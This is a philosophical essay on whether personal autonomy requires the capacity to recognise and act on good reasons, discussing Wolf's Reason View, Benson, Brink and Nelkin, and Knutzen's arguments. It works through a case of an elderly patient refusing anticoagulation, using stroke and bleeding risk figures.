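# Reasons-Responsiveness and Normative Competence as Accounts of Autonomous Choice

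## What it means to call a choice autonomous

Personal autonomy is self-government by an individual. The word joins the Greek for "self" and "law". According to *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* (Knutzen 2020), Greeks of the fifth century BCE seem to have used it mainly for city states that ran their own affairs. Sophocles applied it to a person in *Antigone*, where the chorus says that the heroine, who has buried her brother against the king's orders, goes down to Hades by her own law. In present-day philosophy, a person makes a choice autonomously when it is her own doing, in the sense that gives it a claim to other people's respect. The idea is important in medical ethics, education policy and arguments over free speech and privacy. It differs from moral autonomy, which in the Kantian tradition means the capacity to give oneself the moral law. A person can govern herself in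 choosing a career or a cardiologist without the moral law being involved.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) raises the puzzle of how an agent can fail to govern herself when only she can initiate her own actions. In one sense she is always in charge, yet nearly everyone agrees that brainwashing and addiction can leave her with authority in name only. Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong in such cases. One family of answers holds that a person governs herself only if she can recognise what she has reason to do and can act on it.

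### Mara's refusal

Mara is seventy and has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets blood collect and clot in the heart. A clot causes a stroke if it cuts off blood to the brain. She also has controlled high blood pressure and takes an anti-inflammatory painkiller. Her cardiologist advises an anticoagulant, a drug that makes clots less likely but bleeding more likely. She refuses, then asks an AI assistant to help her plan without it.

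Mara's age, sex and blood pressure give her 3 points on the usual stroke score (CHA2DS2-VASc), and her age and the painkiller give her 2 on the usual bleeding score (HAS-BLED). Vale of York CCG's *Patient / Healthcare Professional Decision Aid* (2016), a leaflet from a local health service body in England, uses national figures from 2014 to show how many people with such scores have a stroke or a major bleed in a year. Of 1,000 people with Mara's stroke score, 37 have a stroke in a year without treatment and 12 have one on an anticoagulant, so the drug prevents 25 strokes. Of 1,000 people with her bleeding score, 7 have a major bleed in a year without the drug, and the drug causes another 12.

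These figures are old, but newer work is consistent with them. In *Practical Recommendations for Anticoagulation in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, Johner and Gencer (2026) estimate that anticoagulation reduces strokes and other clots by two thirds or more. They find a net benefit once stroke risk exceeds 1 to 2 per cent a year, and Mara's risk is 3.7 per cent. *Refining Stroke Risk Assessment in Patients with Device-Detected Atrial Fibrillation* cites the NOAH-AFNET 6 trial, in which the rate of major bleeding was 2.1 per cent a year on the anticoagulant edoxaban and 1.0 per cent in the control group. The trial is only loosely comparable because a device had detected those patients' atrial fibrillation.

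Refusals like Mara's are not rare. Kakkar, Bonaca and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary patients with atrial fibrillation are not anticoagulated despite risks of stroke*, enrolled 704 high-risk patients who were not taking an anticoagulant. Among those with a recorded reason, refusal was the main one for 17.6 per cent, close to the share for a history of serious bleeding. *Beyond anticoagulation* cites a much larger registry in which refusal accounted for 12.5 per cent of untreated patients with a known reason.

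The refusal can have quite different things behind it, and four versions of the case keep them apart.

In version A, Mara knows the stroke risk and prefers it to the bleeding risk. Her preference makes sense on the leaflet's figures if she counts a major bleed as slightly more than twice as bad as a stroke. Many patients are more concerned to avoid a stroke. *Patient preferences for stroke prevention treatments in atrial fibrillation in Asia* cites a study in which Americans would accept 6.3 per cent more risk of lesser bleeds for 1 per cent less risk of a disabling stroke. But it also cites a study in which adults with a history of cardiovascular disease would accept a 2.8 per cent risk of stroke to cut their risk of dying from a bleed by 1 per cent. Their preference is only partly comparable to Mara's, because death is worse than most major bleeds. Still, a sane and well-informed person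 could weigh the outcomes as she does.

In version B, she insists that someone faked the heart tracing behind her diagnosis, and nothing changes her mind. In version C, she agrees that she should take the drug, but dread stops her. In version D, she accepts the general medical facts, including that anticoagulants prevent strokes, but she does not trust the assistant and gives no weight to what it tells her about her own case.

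### Authenticity, non-interference and choosing well

In all four versions, nobody forces or threatens Mara, and she does something her cardiologist thinks unwise, but neither fact is enough to show whether she governs herself.

Freedom from interference concerns what other people do to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) roughly defines freedom as the ability to act on one's desires without constraint, while autonomy concerns the desires that move one to act. In version C, no other person keeps Mara from the tablets, so any problem with her self-government lies in how she comes to leave them alone.

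Choosing autonomously is also different from choosing well. If a hypnotist got Mara to take her tablets every morning, she would be doing the sensible thing without governing herself. Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, argues that autonomous bad choices must also be possible. Paternalism (interfering with or steering a person's choice for that person's own good) is presumptively wrong partly because it conflicts with autonomy. If only good choices were autonomous, interfering with a bad choice would not violate the person's autonomy.

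Authenticity is harder to separate from autonomy. An attitude is authentic when it is truly the person's own, and many philosophers have taken a theory of autonomy to be little more than a theory of authenticity. The encyclopedia more cautiously treats authenticity as one of two families of conditions for autonomy, alongside competence, which is the capacity for rational thought and self-control. Mara's dread in version C shows why this caution is justified. The dread may be a lifelong trait, as much a part of her as her sense of humour. It would then be authentically hers, but whether she is governing herself when it stops her would remain an open question.

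### Something to promote and something to respect

Why does it matter whether a choice is autonomous? Knutzen picks out two practical roles and expects any definition to make sense of both.

Autonomy is worth promoting. People who spend decades in a refugee camp lack worthwhile options, and it is natural to count that as a loss of autonomy. Parents want their children to have good options and the capacity to appreciate them. Promoting the autonomy of a patient such as Mara would mean informing her properly, calming her anxieties and making sure that a lack of money does not narrow her choices.

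Autonomy also gives a choice a claim to respect. If Mara's refusal in version A is autonomous, her cardiologist must give it more weight than the balance of strokes and bleeds alone would justify. As Knutzen says, autonomy makes interference harder to justify, but a strong enough consideration may still justify it.

It is hard to define autonomy in a way that suits both roles. Suppose autonomy involves recognising reasons and acting on them. Is it enough to have the capacity, or must one also exercise it well? If one must exercise it well, the cardiologist could set aside any refusal by showing that it was a mistake, and the claim to respect would give patients little protection. If the capacity is enough, Mara can be autonomous and wrong, but it is less obvious why anyone should promote a capacity that she may not use. Knutzen gives two replies and favours both. One is that the capacity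 is valuable in the way an opportunity is, because it makes a person responsible for her own life, and some kinds of value are open only to responsible people. The other draws on the philosopher T. H. Green, who distinguished the freedom that makes someone responsible from the freedom of someone who succeeds in following reason. Perhaps we should respect people because they are responsible, and mainly promote their success in following reason. For refusals of treatment, at least, the capacity has to come first, because the case for letting Mara decide cannot depend on her deciding correctly.

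Capacities come in degrees, and so does the information people bring to a choice. Someone who smokes in complete ignorance of the danger is less autonomous in doing so than someone who knows it and smokes anyway. But requiring full information would leave almost nobody autonomous, so Knutzen combines a threshold with a scale. A choice must meet a minimum level of understanding to be autonomous at all, and better understanding beyond that makes it more autonomous. This accommodates an example from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, who doubts that anyone would deny autonomy to Columbus merely because the decision to sail west was ill-informed. On Knutzen's view, that decision can be autonomous and still be less so than a better-informed one.

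The threshold for autonomy is contested, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral and political autonomy, most adults who are free of debilitating illness and oppressive conditions must count as having basic autonomy, the status that protects a person from unchecked paternalism. Perhaps few people or none attain ideal autonomy. A person can also have basic autonomy in general but lack autonomy on a single matter, as some addicted smokers do. If Mara lacks autonomy in version C, she may lack it only in her choices about this drug.

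### Reasons, and what people act on

The word "reason" has two senses here. *Reasons for Action* (2016), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, follows T. M. Scanlon in describing a normative reason as "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in a certain way. Such a consideration is a reason whether or not anyone notices it. A motivating reason is the consideration for which a person acts. The entry's example is a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it, and an honest minister may act for that reason. A corrupt minister may act because the tax will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That benefit motivates her, but it is not a normative reason for her, as minister, to introduce the tax.

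Normative reasons can also conflict. The 25 strokes are a reason for Mara to take the drug and the 12 bleeds are a reason not to, and what she ought to do depends on how they weigh against each other. In version A her motivating reason, the bleeding risk, is a good normative reason, even if her cardiologist thinks the stroke risk outweighs it. In version B she acts on the thought that the tracing is a fake. The tracing is genuine, so that thought gives her no normative reason to refuse, though it may explain why refusing looks sensible to her. In version C she sees the normative reason for taking the drug and judges it sufficient, but does not act on it.

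### Responding to reasons and responding to one's own reasoning

Most philosophers who write about personal autonomy have tried to define it without mentioning normative reasons. Their accounts are formal, which means they define autonomy by the structure or history of a person's attitudes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, the modern discussion began in the 1970s with Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, who held roughly that a person acts autonomously when she has a higher-order desire to be moved by the desire that does move her. A hypnotist could plant the higher-order desire too, so John Christman added a condition on how the person came by her attitudes. On Knutzen's definition, formal accounts put no limit on what a person may autonomously choose and do not require that she be able to recognise genuine reasons. On a simple version of Frankfurt's test,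 Mara passes in version A if she endorses her preference, fails in version C because she would rather the dread did not move her, and may well pass in version B, where she fully endorses her refusal.

Anyone who finds that last result hard to accept will want to add a requirement about reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on personal autonomy distinguishes two such requirements, responsiveness to reasoning and responsiveness to reasons. Responsiveness to reasoning is the capacity to assess one's motives in light of one's other beliefs and desires, and to adjust them accordingly. A person can have this capacity while being wrong about nearly everything. The requirement is appealing because of cases of indoctrination, where someone whose upbringing left her unable to question her own attitudes seems to be governed by whoever brought her up. Responsiveness to reasons also requires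 that the person, or the process that produces her motives, be responsive to a sufficiently wide range of the reasons there actually are.

Version B shows the difference if we suppose that Mara does examine her belief about the tracing. She checks it against her other beliefs, and they all support it: the clinic needed patients, the technician looked nervous, and the second opinion came from a friend of the first doctor. Her inference from there is faultless, because someone without atrial fibrillation doesn't need a drug for it. An account that requires only good reasoning from her own beliefs gives little basis for objecting to her choice, but one that requires responsiveness to reasons gives a clear basis, because the actual state of her heart can no longer affect what she does.

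The encyclopedia offers two possible explanations of why losing touch with the facts would count as failing to govern oneself, rather than as governing oneself badly. The first is that doing something very poorly may amount, past a certain point, to not doing it. The second is that the person may not have authorised the choice. Mara presumably wants to do what she has good reason to do, so if her refusal is contrary to that, there is a sense in which she never authorised it. The second explanation seems better, since it starts from a commitment of Mara's own. O'Shea's *Autonomy and Orthonomy* responds to critics who dismiss autonomy as an arbitrary kind of psychological harmony by arguing that autonomy itself depends on responsiveness to reasons. The best-known accounts of such responsiveness, both of which began as theories of responsibility, are Susan Wolf's Reason View, which ties free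 and responsible agency to the ability to act in accordance with what Wolf calls the True and the Good, and John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's moderate reasons-responsiveness.

The encyclopedia entry also uses Othello to raise an objection. Othello kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has been unfaithful, and the act is still his own. The entry argues that it would have been his own even if jealousy had left him unable to take in the evidence. If so, a person can govern herself, in a minimal way, without being able to understand the significance of what she is doing. This is persuasive as a point about authorship, and it applies to Mara, whose refusal in version B is her own. But it does not follow that her cardiologist must respect the refusal. The Othello example can't establish that, because nobody is bound to respect a murder, even when it is clearly the murderer's own act.

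## Susan Wolf's Reason View and the idea of normative competence

Susan Wolf developed the Reason View as a theory of moral responsibility. A person is morally responsible in this sense if she can deserve praise or blame for what she does. The view is still relevant to Mara because Wolf arrived at it by criticising accounts like Frankfurt's. She described a man who passes their tests, argued that he is not free, and concluded that he lacks the ability to recognise and act on good reasons.

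### JoJo and the deepest self

Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, criticised what she called the deep-self view, which Frankfurt shares with the philosophers Gary Watson and Charles Taylor. According to this view, a person acts freely when her will controls what she does and her deepest self controls her will. Frankfurt locates the deepest self in higher-order desires, and Watson locates it in a person's judgements about what is good. The view handles many ordinary cases well. It implies that a kleptomaniac does not act freely when she steals on an urge she would disown, and that a hypnotised man does not act freely because his will comes from someone else. The view also appeals to compatibilists, who think that people can be free even if earlier events determine everything they do, because it does not require free actions to lack prior causes.

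In Wolf's example, JoJo is the favourite son of Jo the First, the sadistic dictator of a small country. His father gives him a special education and often keeps him at his side during the day's business, and JoJo takes him as a model. As an adult, JoJo sends people to prison, to death or to the torture chamber on a whim, and nobody coerces him. When he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, he answers with a resounding yes. He therefore acts from his deepest self, and the deep-self view counts him as free. Wolf doubts that he is responsible for what he does, because he had no power over his upbringing and it is unclear whether anyone with such a childhood could have turned out differently.

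On Wolf's view, nobody has control over their deepest self, so JoJo's lack of it does not set him apart. A woman can step back from the values her parents and teachers gave her, but the self that steps back is their product too. Only a self shaped by nothing outside it would have this control, and Wolf doubts that such a self makes sense. In her book *Freedom Within Reason* (1990), she calls this extreme independence "autonomy", a much stronger notion than self-government, and argues that nobody has reason to want it. According to *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*, Fischer and Ravizza's (1992) review of the book, the independent agent would have to be able to choose on no basis even when she had a perfectly good one.

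Wolf therefore suggests that "we may need simply to be a certain way," whether or not it was in our power to become so. In the 1987 paper, this quality is sanity, in a sense she adapts from the M'Naghten rule, the English legal test under which a sane defendant knows what he is doing and whether it is right or wrong. Wolf's sane person can recognise and appreciate the world as it is, including what is valuable in it. JoJo cannot, because his upbringing left him with mistaken values that he has no means of correcting.

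Not everyone shares Wolf's reaction to JoJo. In *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, Faraci and Shoemaker (2010) asked students at an American university to rate his blameworthiness from 1 to 7, with thirty students rating each version of the story. A dictator with no described childhood scored 5.8 on average. A JoJo very close to Wolf's scored 4.77, and no student found him wholly blameless. In a third version, JoJo spends a year abroad at 21 and learns that other rulers respect their subjects. He scored 4.93, not significantly different from the second version. The samples were small, but the results fit Wolf's view better than Faraci and Shoemaker allow. Wolf says we give comparable people, such as the slaveowners of the 1850s, "less than full responsibility", and the students did blame JoJo less when they knew about his childhood.

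Faraci and Shoemaker have a better objection, which does not depend on the survey. JoJo does not know that torture is wrong, but it does not follow that he is unable to know it. Anyone who ties freedom to a capacity has to distinguish ignorance from incapacity, which is hard to do from the outside. In version B, nothing has changed Mara's mind about the heart tracing, which suggests but does not prove that she cannot take the evidence in.

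JoJo's cruelty is also plainly his own in one sense, since it shows what he is like. Russell (2024), in *Deep Responsibility and “Morality”*, notes that Watson regards this as a core kind of responsibility, distinct from the kind that makes it fair to hold someone to account. Wolf calls it superficial. Watson seems right that it is real, and the deep-self view may be a good account of it. But, like Othello's ownership of his crime, it does not settle whether others must respect the choice. Zhang, in *Bringing the deep self back to the racecourse*, defends a revised version of the deep-self view while accepting that a person can be blameworthy for a wrong that did not come from her deep self.

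### The ability to do the right thing for the right reasons

By 1990 Wolf had developed the sanity condition into the Reason View. On this view, the freedom that responsibility requires is the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons or, in her phrase, to act in accordance with the True and the Good. "Reason" here means whatever faculties generally lead people to true beliefs and good values. JoJo acts from his deepest self, but he cannot guide his actions by the reasons that actually exist.

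The view is less demanding than the capital letters suggest. It requires only an ability, so a person can satisfy it and still choose badly. Wolf also denies that there is always a single right choice. Fischer and Ravizza describe her as a pluralist who holds that reason limits which values are acceptable but does not determine a single set, even for a particular person in a particular community. A free person must be able to see enough of the reasons for the purposes at hand, but not all of them. Mara in version A easily meets this standard because she can appreciate the cases for and against the drug.

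Wolf has to assume that some values are better than others by a non-arbitrary standard. In the book she defends this assumption as a weak one that conflicts only with quite extreme forms of scepticism about value. Faraci and Shoemaker think she treats moral facts too much like facts about physical objects, as if any sane person could see them.

### Why acting badly requires an alternative and acting well does not

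The Reason View has the odd consequence that blame requires the ability to do otherwise but praise does not. Wolf (1980) had defended this asymmetry in *Asymmetrical freedom*, ten years before the book. Suppose a woman sees a boy drowning and jumps in without stopping to deliberate. She understands the situation so well, and cares so much, that she could not have stayed on the beach. Wolf thinks she deserves praise anyway. But suppose a man steals, and a deprived childhood has left him unable to do the right thing for the right reasons. He does not deserve blame, because he could not have acted well.

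Wolf gets this result from a single condition for both cases, the ability to act well. The rescuer shows that she has this ability by using it, but the thief did not use it, so one has to ask whether he had it.

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid would have disagreed with Wolf about the rescuer. An ancient author had written that the Roman statesman Cato was good because he could not be otherwise, and Reid replied that this, taken literally, praises Cato's natural constitution and not Cato. Wolf's verdict seems better, because a witness who cannot bring herself to lie is no less in charge of her testimony than one who is tempted to.

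Fischer and Ravizza dispute the other half of the asymmetry, the claim about acting badly. In their example, Joe has decided to push a child off a pier. Max also wants the child dead and worries that Joe may lose his nerve, so he has secretly put a device in Joe's brain. If Joe shows any sign of wavering, Max will use the device to make him go through with it. Joe never wavers, and he pushes the child for his own reasons without Max intervening. Joe could not have done otherwise, yet he is surely to blame.

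Fischer and Ravizza pair this with a story about a good act. Martha rescues a drowning child, and if she had thought of walking away, irresistible guilt would have driven her into the water. Like Joe, she is responsible even though she had no alternative. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that responsibility doesn't require an alternative for either good or bad actions. They think Wolf went wrong by considering only bad actions in which the factor that undermines responsibility, such as kleptomania, actually helps to produce the act, whereas Max's device plays no part in producing Joe's.

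The best reply starts from Wolf's definition of an ability. As Russell quotes it, a person is able to do something if she has the necessary capacities, skills and knowledge, and if nothing interferes with or prevents their use. Max would have interfered with Joe, but he didn't. Joe could tell that drowning a child is wrong and could control his conduct, and nothing interfered with either capacity. In that sense he was able to spare the child, and Wolf can blame him. Fischer and Ravizza read the definition differently and say that Joe lacked the ability because the device would have defeated any attempt to spare the child. But the first reading fits the reason for blaming Joe, which is that his faculties were working when he chose to kill. Dana Nelkin, the main later defender of the asymmetry, also relies on an ability that a merely potential interferer does not remove.

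The reply has drawbacks. Fischer and Ravizza also consider a narrower thesis of Wolf's, that a person does not deserve blame for a bad act if her own psychology determined it. They test it by having Max implant in Joe an irresistible desire to push the child, which stays dormant unless Joe starts to reconsider. Joe still seems blameworthy. It is harder to say here that nothing stands in his way, because the obstacle is part of his own mind, although the desire still has no effect on what he does. And if obstacles that have no effect do not count, the rescuer may have been able to stay on the beach, since only her own good judgement kept her from it. The asymmetry then loses some of its most striking examples. Wolf's underlying claim that the ability to act well is the one that matters still stands, and a theory of autonomy needs only that claim.

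Fischer and Ravizza concede that a weaker asymmetry might be true, one limited to cases where whatever made the act inevitable also brought it about. But they say this would not help Wolf with determinism, because if the distant past and the laws of nature make every act inevitable, nobody would be to blame for anything. Wolf responds with the example of Rose, a professor who watches television when she ought to be marking exams. Physical laws fix every movement of Rose's body, but her psychology leaves both choices open, and Wolf thinks this is enough freedom. Fischer and Ravizza suspect the example is persuasive because so little is at stake. If Rose had committed a murder, it would seem unfair to blame her for something she was physically unable to avoid. This may be a serious problem for a theory of blame, but it matters less to Mara's cardiologist, because determinism, if true, applies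 equally to every patient and so gives no reason to respect one refusal and not another.

### Benson on upbringing, oppression and self-worth

Paul Benson gave a similar account of free agency in "Freedom and Value" (1987). He argued that a free agent must be able to appreciate the values and norms that bear on what she does, and that a person can lack this ability even when she acts on desires she fully endorses. This ability, together with the ability to act on those values and norms, is called normative competence.

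Benson (1990), in *Feminist Second Thoughts About Free Agency*, put the idea to political use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* places the essay among attempts to rehabilitate autonomy after earlier feminists had criticised it as an ideal for self-sufficient men. A sexist upbringing, unlike JoJo's, can be entirely ordinary. A girl may learn from relatives and advertisements that her worth depends on her looks. If she later reflects on this belief and endorses it, a formal account gives no reason to think her less free. On Benson's approach, her upbringing has made her less free if it has damaged her capacity to see that the belief is false. The damage may be limited to this subject, leaving her an excellent judge of physics, money and other people's characters.

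Benson says the competence view helps to explain why women's work of reclaiming their agency in a sexist society is difficult but possible. The work is difficult because the damaged capacity is the one a woman would use to notice the damage. But the damage is seldom complete, and her other capacities and other people can help to repair it.

Lee (2022), in *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression*, attributes to Natalie Stoljar the claim that people who have internalised oppressive norms lack normative competence, which on Stoljar's account requires true beliefs as well as critical reflection. This requirement is stronger than Wolf's and less attractive. A woman may believe something false about her own worth and still be able to discover the truth. If the false belief were enough to make her incompetent, it would be easy to dismiss the choices of the people the theory was meant to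 help.

Benson later came to think that competence was not enough for free agency. In "Free Agency and Self-Worth" (1994), he adapted the film *Gaslight*, in which a husband manipulates his wife into believing that she is losing her mind. In Benson's version, the husband is a sincere doctor who relies on the medicine of the 1880s and takes his wife's lively imagination for a symptom of illness. She believes him and stops trusting herself. She may still be able to tell good reasons from bad and control what she does, but she has lost the sense that she is fit to make decisions and answer for them. Benson concluded that free agents need this sense of their own worth, and he moved from asking whether a person is competent to asking whether she regards herself as competent to answer to others.

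The wife's case is a good reason to add a condition about self-worth, but a poor reason to drop the competence condition, since JoJo has no shortage of self-worth. Knutzen argues, relatedly, that views requiring self-respect but not a capacity to recognise reasons are open to many of his objections to formal accounts. The wife's problem is fairly common in medicine too. If Mara's family told her often enough that she was confused, she might leave every decision to them even though she understood the leaflet perfectly well.

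### The cognitive and volitional parts of competence

Wolf divides the ability to act well into an ability of thought, to know what is right, and an ability of execution, to act on that knowledge. David Brink and Dana Nelkin make the same division in "Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility" (2013). On their account, the cognitive part of normative competence is the capacity to recognise the reasons and norms that apply. The volitional part is the capacity to form intentions that match one's judgement and to carry them out despite fear, temptation or distraction.

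The cognitive and volitional parts of normative competence can fail separately. JoJo has plenty of resolve but cannot see what is wrong with torture. In version B, Mara has a similar problem with a medical fact, while in version C her volitional competence is in doubt. Brink and Nelkin count paralysing fears and irresistible urges as volitional impairments when the person can neither overcome them nor find a way around them. So if Mara could take the tablet with her daughter sitting beside her at breakfast, and could arrange for that to happen, she has more control than one would infer from her untouched tablets.

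Brink and Nelkin distinguish competence from situational control, which a competent person can lose when, for example, someone holds a gun to her head. They think blame is fair only if the person had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong, which requires both competence and situational control. Brink later developed the approach in a book on criminal law, and Morse (2023), in *Criminal Responsibility Reconsidered*, observes that it is neutral on whether freedom is compatible with determinism.

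R. Jay Wallace, another philosopher of responsibility, disagrees about opportunity. His version of normative competence also has two parts: the power to grasp and apply moral reasons, and the power to regulate one's behaviour by them. But he thinks it is enough to have these powers in general. Russell reports that Wallace compares a wrongdoer to a professional athlete who drops an easy catch. It was reasonable to expect the catch, whether or not the athlete could have made it at that moment.

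The particular occasion seems to matter more for autonomy than Wallace allows. Suppose Mara has excellent general judgement, but the clinic gives her two minutes and a page of jargon. She is competent, yet her refusal that morning may not have drawn on her competence. This is one reason Knutzen prefers the term "normative capacity" to "normative competence", which suggests something stable and internal. "Normative capacity" can cover the ability to use one's competence in a particular situation.

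Once particular circumstances count, though, it is hard to decide which ones should. Russell argues that Wolf's distinction between JoJo and Rose is unconvincing, because any failure to act well may have some explanation in a person's childhood, culture or lack of sleep, and the excuse could spread to everyone. But an explanation for a failure need not show that the person was unable to succeed. A bad night may explain why Rose watched television without having made her unable to mark even one exam. Wolf accepts that such abilities come in degrees, so her view needs a threshold, as Knutzen's does.

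### An agent brainwashed into goodness

Wolf and the early Benson wrote about freedom and responsibility, but Knutzen says their views became models for thinking about personal autonomy. He lists Stoljar, Antti Kauppinen, John McDowell and George Sher among those who have defended normative-capacity accounts of autonomy. Applying the idea to autonomy means considering more than moral reasons, since Mara's decision concerns her own health and perhaps neither option is immoral. It also exposes the Reason View to an objection about authenticity.

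Alfred Mele objects to the Reason View with the case of a man who sets out to become evil. The man cultivates cruel values and destroys his own sensitivity to anything good. Someone then restores that sensitivity by brainwashing him. If the Reason View were a complete theory of autonomy, he would govern himself from that moment, because he can now do the right thing for the right reasons, which is all the view requires. Mele finds this implausible, since what the brainwashing produces is in no way the man's own. Sider draws out the same feature of Wolf's position in *Wolf on Freedom*. JoJo's upbringing took away his freedom and a conventional upbringing does not, only because JoJo's taught him the wrong values, so on this view brainwashing that instills the right values does no harm to freedom.

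The strength of the objection depends on what the brainwashers did. If they installed a complete set of kind values and the man just acts them out, his good deeds seem to be theirs, as Mara's taking her tablets would be the hypnotist's doing. The objection seems weaker if they restored only his ability to see reasons, and he then thought things over and gave up cruelty. Mara's case would be similar if her belief that the tracing was faked came from a delusional illness, and she looked at the evidence again after doctors treated her against her will and she recovered. The doctors may have wronged her, but her new decision about the anticoagulant would still seem to be her own, and more so than the old one.

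Wolf could use this comparison in her defence, but it does not remove the difficulty. Mara did not choose her illness and would presumably be glad to be rid of it, whereas Mele's man chose his condition and would have fought to keep it. I doubt that anyone could give him the ability to appreciate kindness without making him care about it to some extent, so even the milder procedure would turn him against the person he had made of himself. The objection therefore succeeds against the Reason View as a complete theory of autonomy. Competence could still be one requirement among others, because the man's new ability to recognise good reasons is not the problem. He needs some further connection to the values he acts on, and the Reason View does not include an account of how long he would have to live with them, or what he would have to do, before they became his.

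## Arguments for and against requiring a capacity to recognise good reasons

Mele's brainwashed man shows that competence is not enough for autonomy. A formal theorist will ask why it is necessary. If what the man lacks is the right connection to his own values, perhaps a good account of that connection would fully explain autonomy. Knutzen offers three arguments as a prima facie case that it would not, because to choose autonomously a person also needs the capacity to recognise and respond to the reasons that bear on her choice. She need not use this capacity well, and she may need other things too.

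### The argument from responsibility

Knutzen's first argument has four premises.

1. A person who makes a choice autonomously is responsible for it.
2. She is responsible in a strong sense. She earns credit or criticism for how well she chose, and other people have reason to let her live with the consequences.
3. Someone who cannot recognise the reasons bearing on a choice, or cannot act on them, is not responsible for it in this strong sense.
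4. A person can meet every condition of a formal account without being able to recognise those reasons.

It follows that meeting the conditions of a formal account is not enough for autonomy.

People's judgements about paternalism reflect a link between autonomy and responsibility. John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. Stopping him is easier to justify than stopping a man who knows the danger and wants to cross anyway, and a natural explanation is that the ignorant man is less responsible for what he is doing. A lack of options similarly reduces both autonomy and responsibility. In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, a man who has fallen into a pit can decide little more than when to nap and which way to turn his head. Knutzen adds that one might have thought less of him for wasting his talents on video games before he fell, but it would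 be absurd to despise his lack of ambition in the pit.

Paternalism might instead be objectionable because people usually know their own interests best and dislike being forced. Knutzen replies that paternalism can wrong someone even when the person interfering knows better, and that strong-willed people do not deserve more protection than docile ones. He admits he is betting that no such alternative will fully explain the objection to paternalism.

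The argument depends most on its third premise, which relies on Watson's distinction between conduct that shows what a person is like and conduct for which it is fair to hold her to account. Formal accounts are well suited to the first. If Mara reflects on her preference and endorses it, her refusal shows something about her priorities. But Knutzen compares a person who cannot tell good options from bad to someone throwing darts blindfolded, whose aim it would be odd to criticise. He also asks the reader to imagine a precocious seven-year-old who wants to do something dangerous. She might have a settled outlook of her own, and she might also be sensitive to the considerations for and against the activity. Knutzen expects most people to agree that the sensitivity would give her a stronger claim against interference than the outlook would.

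The example is persuasive about children and danger, but other cases give the third premise less support. A man with no eye for colour may paint his house orange and purple. His neighbours have no right to repaint it, even if he will never be able to see what they object to. His claim to choose the colours seems to rest on his owning the house. Knutzen could answer that the man has other relevant capacities, since he can notice that visitors dislike the colours and decide how much he cares. That is a fair answer, but it means that the third premise is true only of a fairly general capacity, because a person can have a claim to make a choice without being able to appreciate every reason that bears on it.

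### Ignorance of facts and ignorance of values

Knutzen's second argument is that ignorance of the facts can make a choice less autonomous, and that ignorance of values is not relevantly different. If both premises are true, ignorance of values can also make a choice less autonomous. A formal account cannot allow this because it sets no requirement about what is really valuable.

Michael McKenna rejects the premise about facts. In his example, Tal wants to help his sick friend Daphne and gives her a medicine from the cabinet, but it is mislabelled and is actually poison. McKenna thinks that Tal is not morally responsible for poisoning Daphne but still acts autonomously, because in attempting to help her he rules himself by a principle he has chosen, which is always to attempt to help those who suffer innocently.

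Two of Mele's examples suggest the opposite. Connie chooses an investment plan, but the company offering the plans systematically deceives her about them. King George wants to rule for the good of his kingdom, but his staff distort the information he receives, so he rules against his own deepest commitments. Mele concludes that both lack autonomy in these matters. McKenna finds this conclusion appealing but thinks the appeal comes from our sense that Connie and George are not morally responsible for the results.

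Knutzen replies that Tal looks autonomous only because of how McKenna words the principle. If the principle were simply to help his friends, Tal would have failed to follow it, and surely he cares about Daphne's recovery rather than his own attempt. Rewording the principle as "do whatever your evidence supports" does not help either, since George cares about his kingdom and not about the reports on his desk. Knutzen also argues that nobody would call a man autonomous if he had admirable principles but no power to act on them. Ignorance deprives people of control too, so it would be arbitrary to hold that powerlessness undermines autonomy but ignorance does not.

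Taylor defends Tal differently in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, denying that either false beliefs or ignorance compromise a person's autonomy. Whether a patient directs her own decision is a fact about her, not about the medicine's side effects. Taylor thinks deception can compromise autonomy, however, because a successful deceiver takes over the direction of the decision. On this view, Connie and George lose autonomy to the people who direct their decisions, but Tal keeps his because nobody else directs him.

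Knutzen thinks the source of the misinformation makes no difference in itself. To test this, we can suppose that George's staff are honest but use a faulty method for counting the harvest. Nobody is controlling him now, and Taylor seems right that his decisions are his own. But he taxes starving villages because he believes their barns are full. He makes decisions but doesn't govern the kingdom in any way he would recognise, and governing oneself plausibly also involves more than making decisions. The premise about facts still holds, provided it concerns how far a person governs her life and not whether her decisions are her own.

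The premise about values is harder to defend. Knutzen imagines a smoker who knows exactly what cigarettes may do to her health but has no idea what is good for her, or that the danger gives her any reason to stop. She seems no better able to judge whether smoking is worth it than a smoker who has never heard of the danger. What is worth choosing depends on both facts and values, so a person who is ignorant of either cannot work it out.

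According to Knutzen, Suzy Killmister argued in "Autonomy and False Beliefs" (2013) that false factual beliefs tend to impair autonomy but false principles and values do not. Her later theory, in *Taking the Measure of Autonomy* (2017), suggests a reason. According to Mitchell-Yellin's review of the book, a person's values, goals and intentions commit her to certain things, and much of autonomy consists in living up to these commitments. A false belief can make her fail to do what she intends, as it does with Tal, but a false value cannot make her fail in this way because it helps to set the standard by which she succeeds or fails. So if George values conquest above his subjects' lives and receives accurate reports, he lives up to his commitments by waging war.

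This is a principled reason to treat facts and values differently, which Knutzen asks formal theorists to provide. How much it achieves depends on what people are committed to. Suppose George's reports are accurate, but his tutors taught him that a kingdom flourishes when its nobles are rich, whatever happens to everyone else. His laws make the nobles rich. He has succeeded if that was his aim, but if he wanted the kingdom to flourish, he has failed as badly as he did when his staff were lying. Knutzen complained that the verdict about Tal depended on a convenient description of his principle. The same complaint applies to both sides here, because Killmister needs a narrow description of what George cares about and Knutzen needs a broad one.

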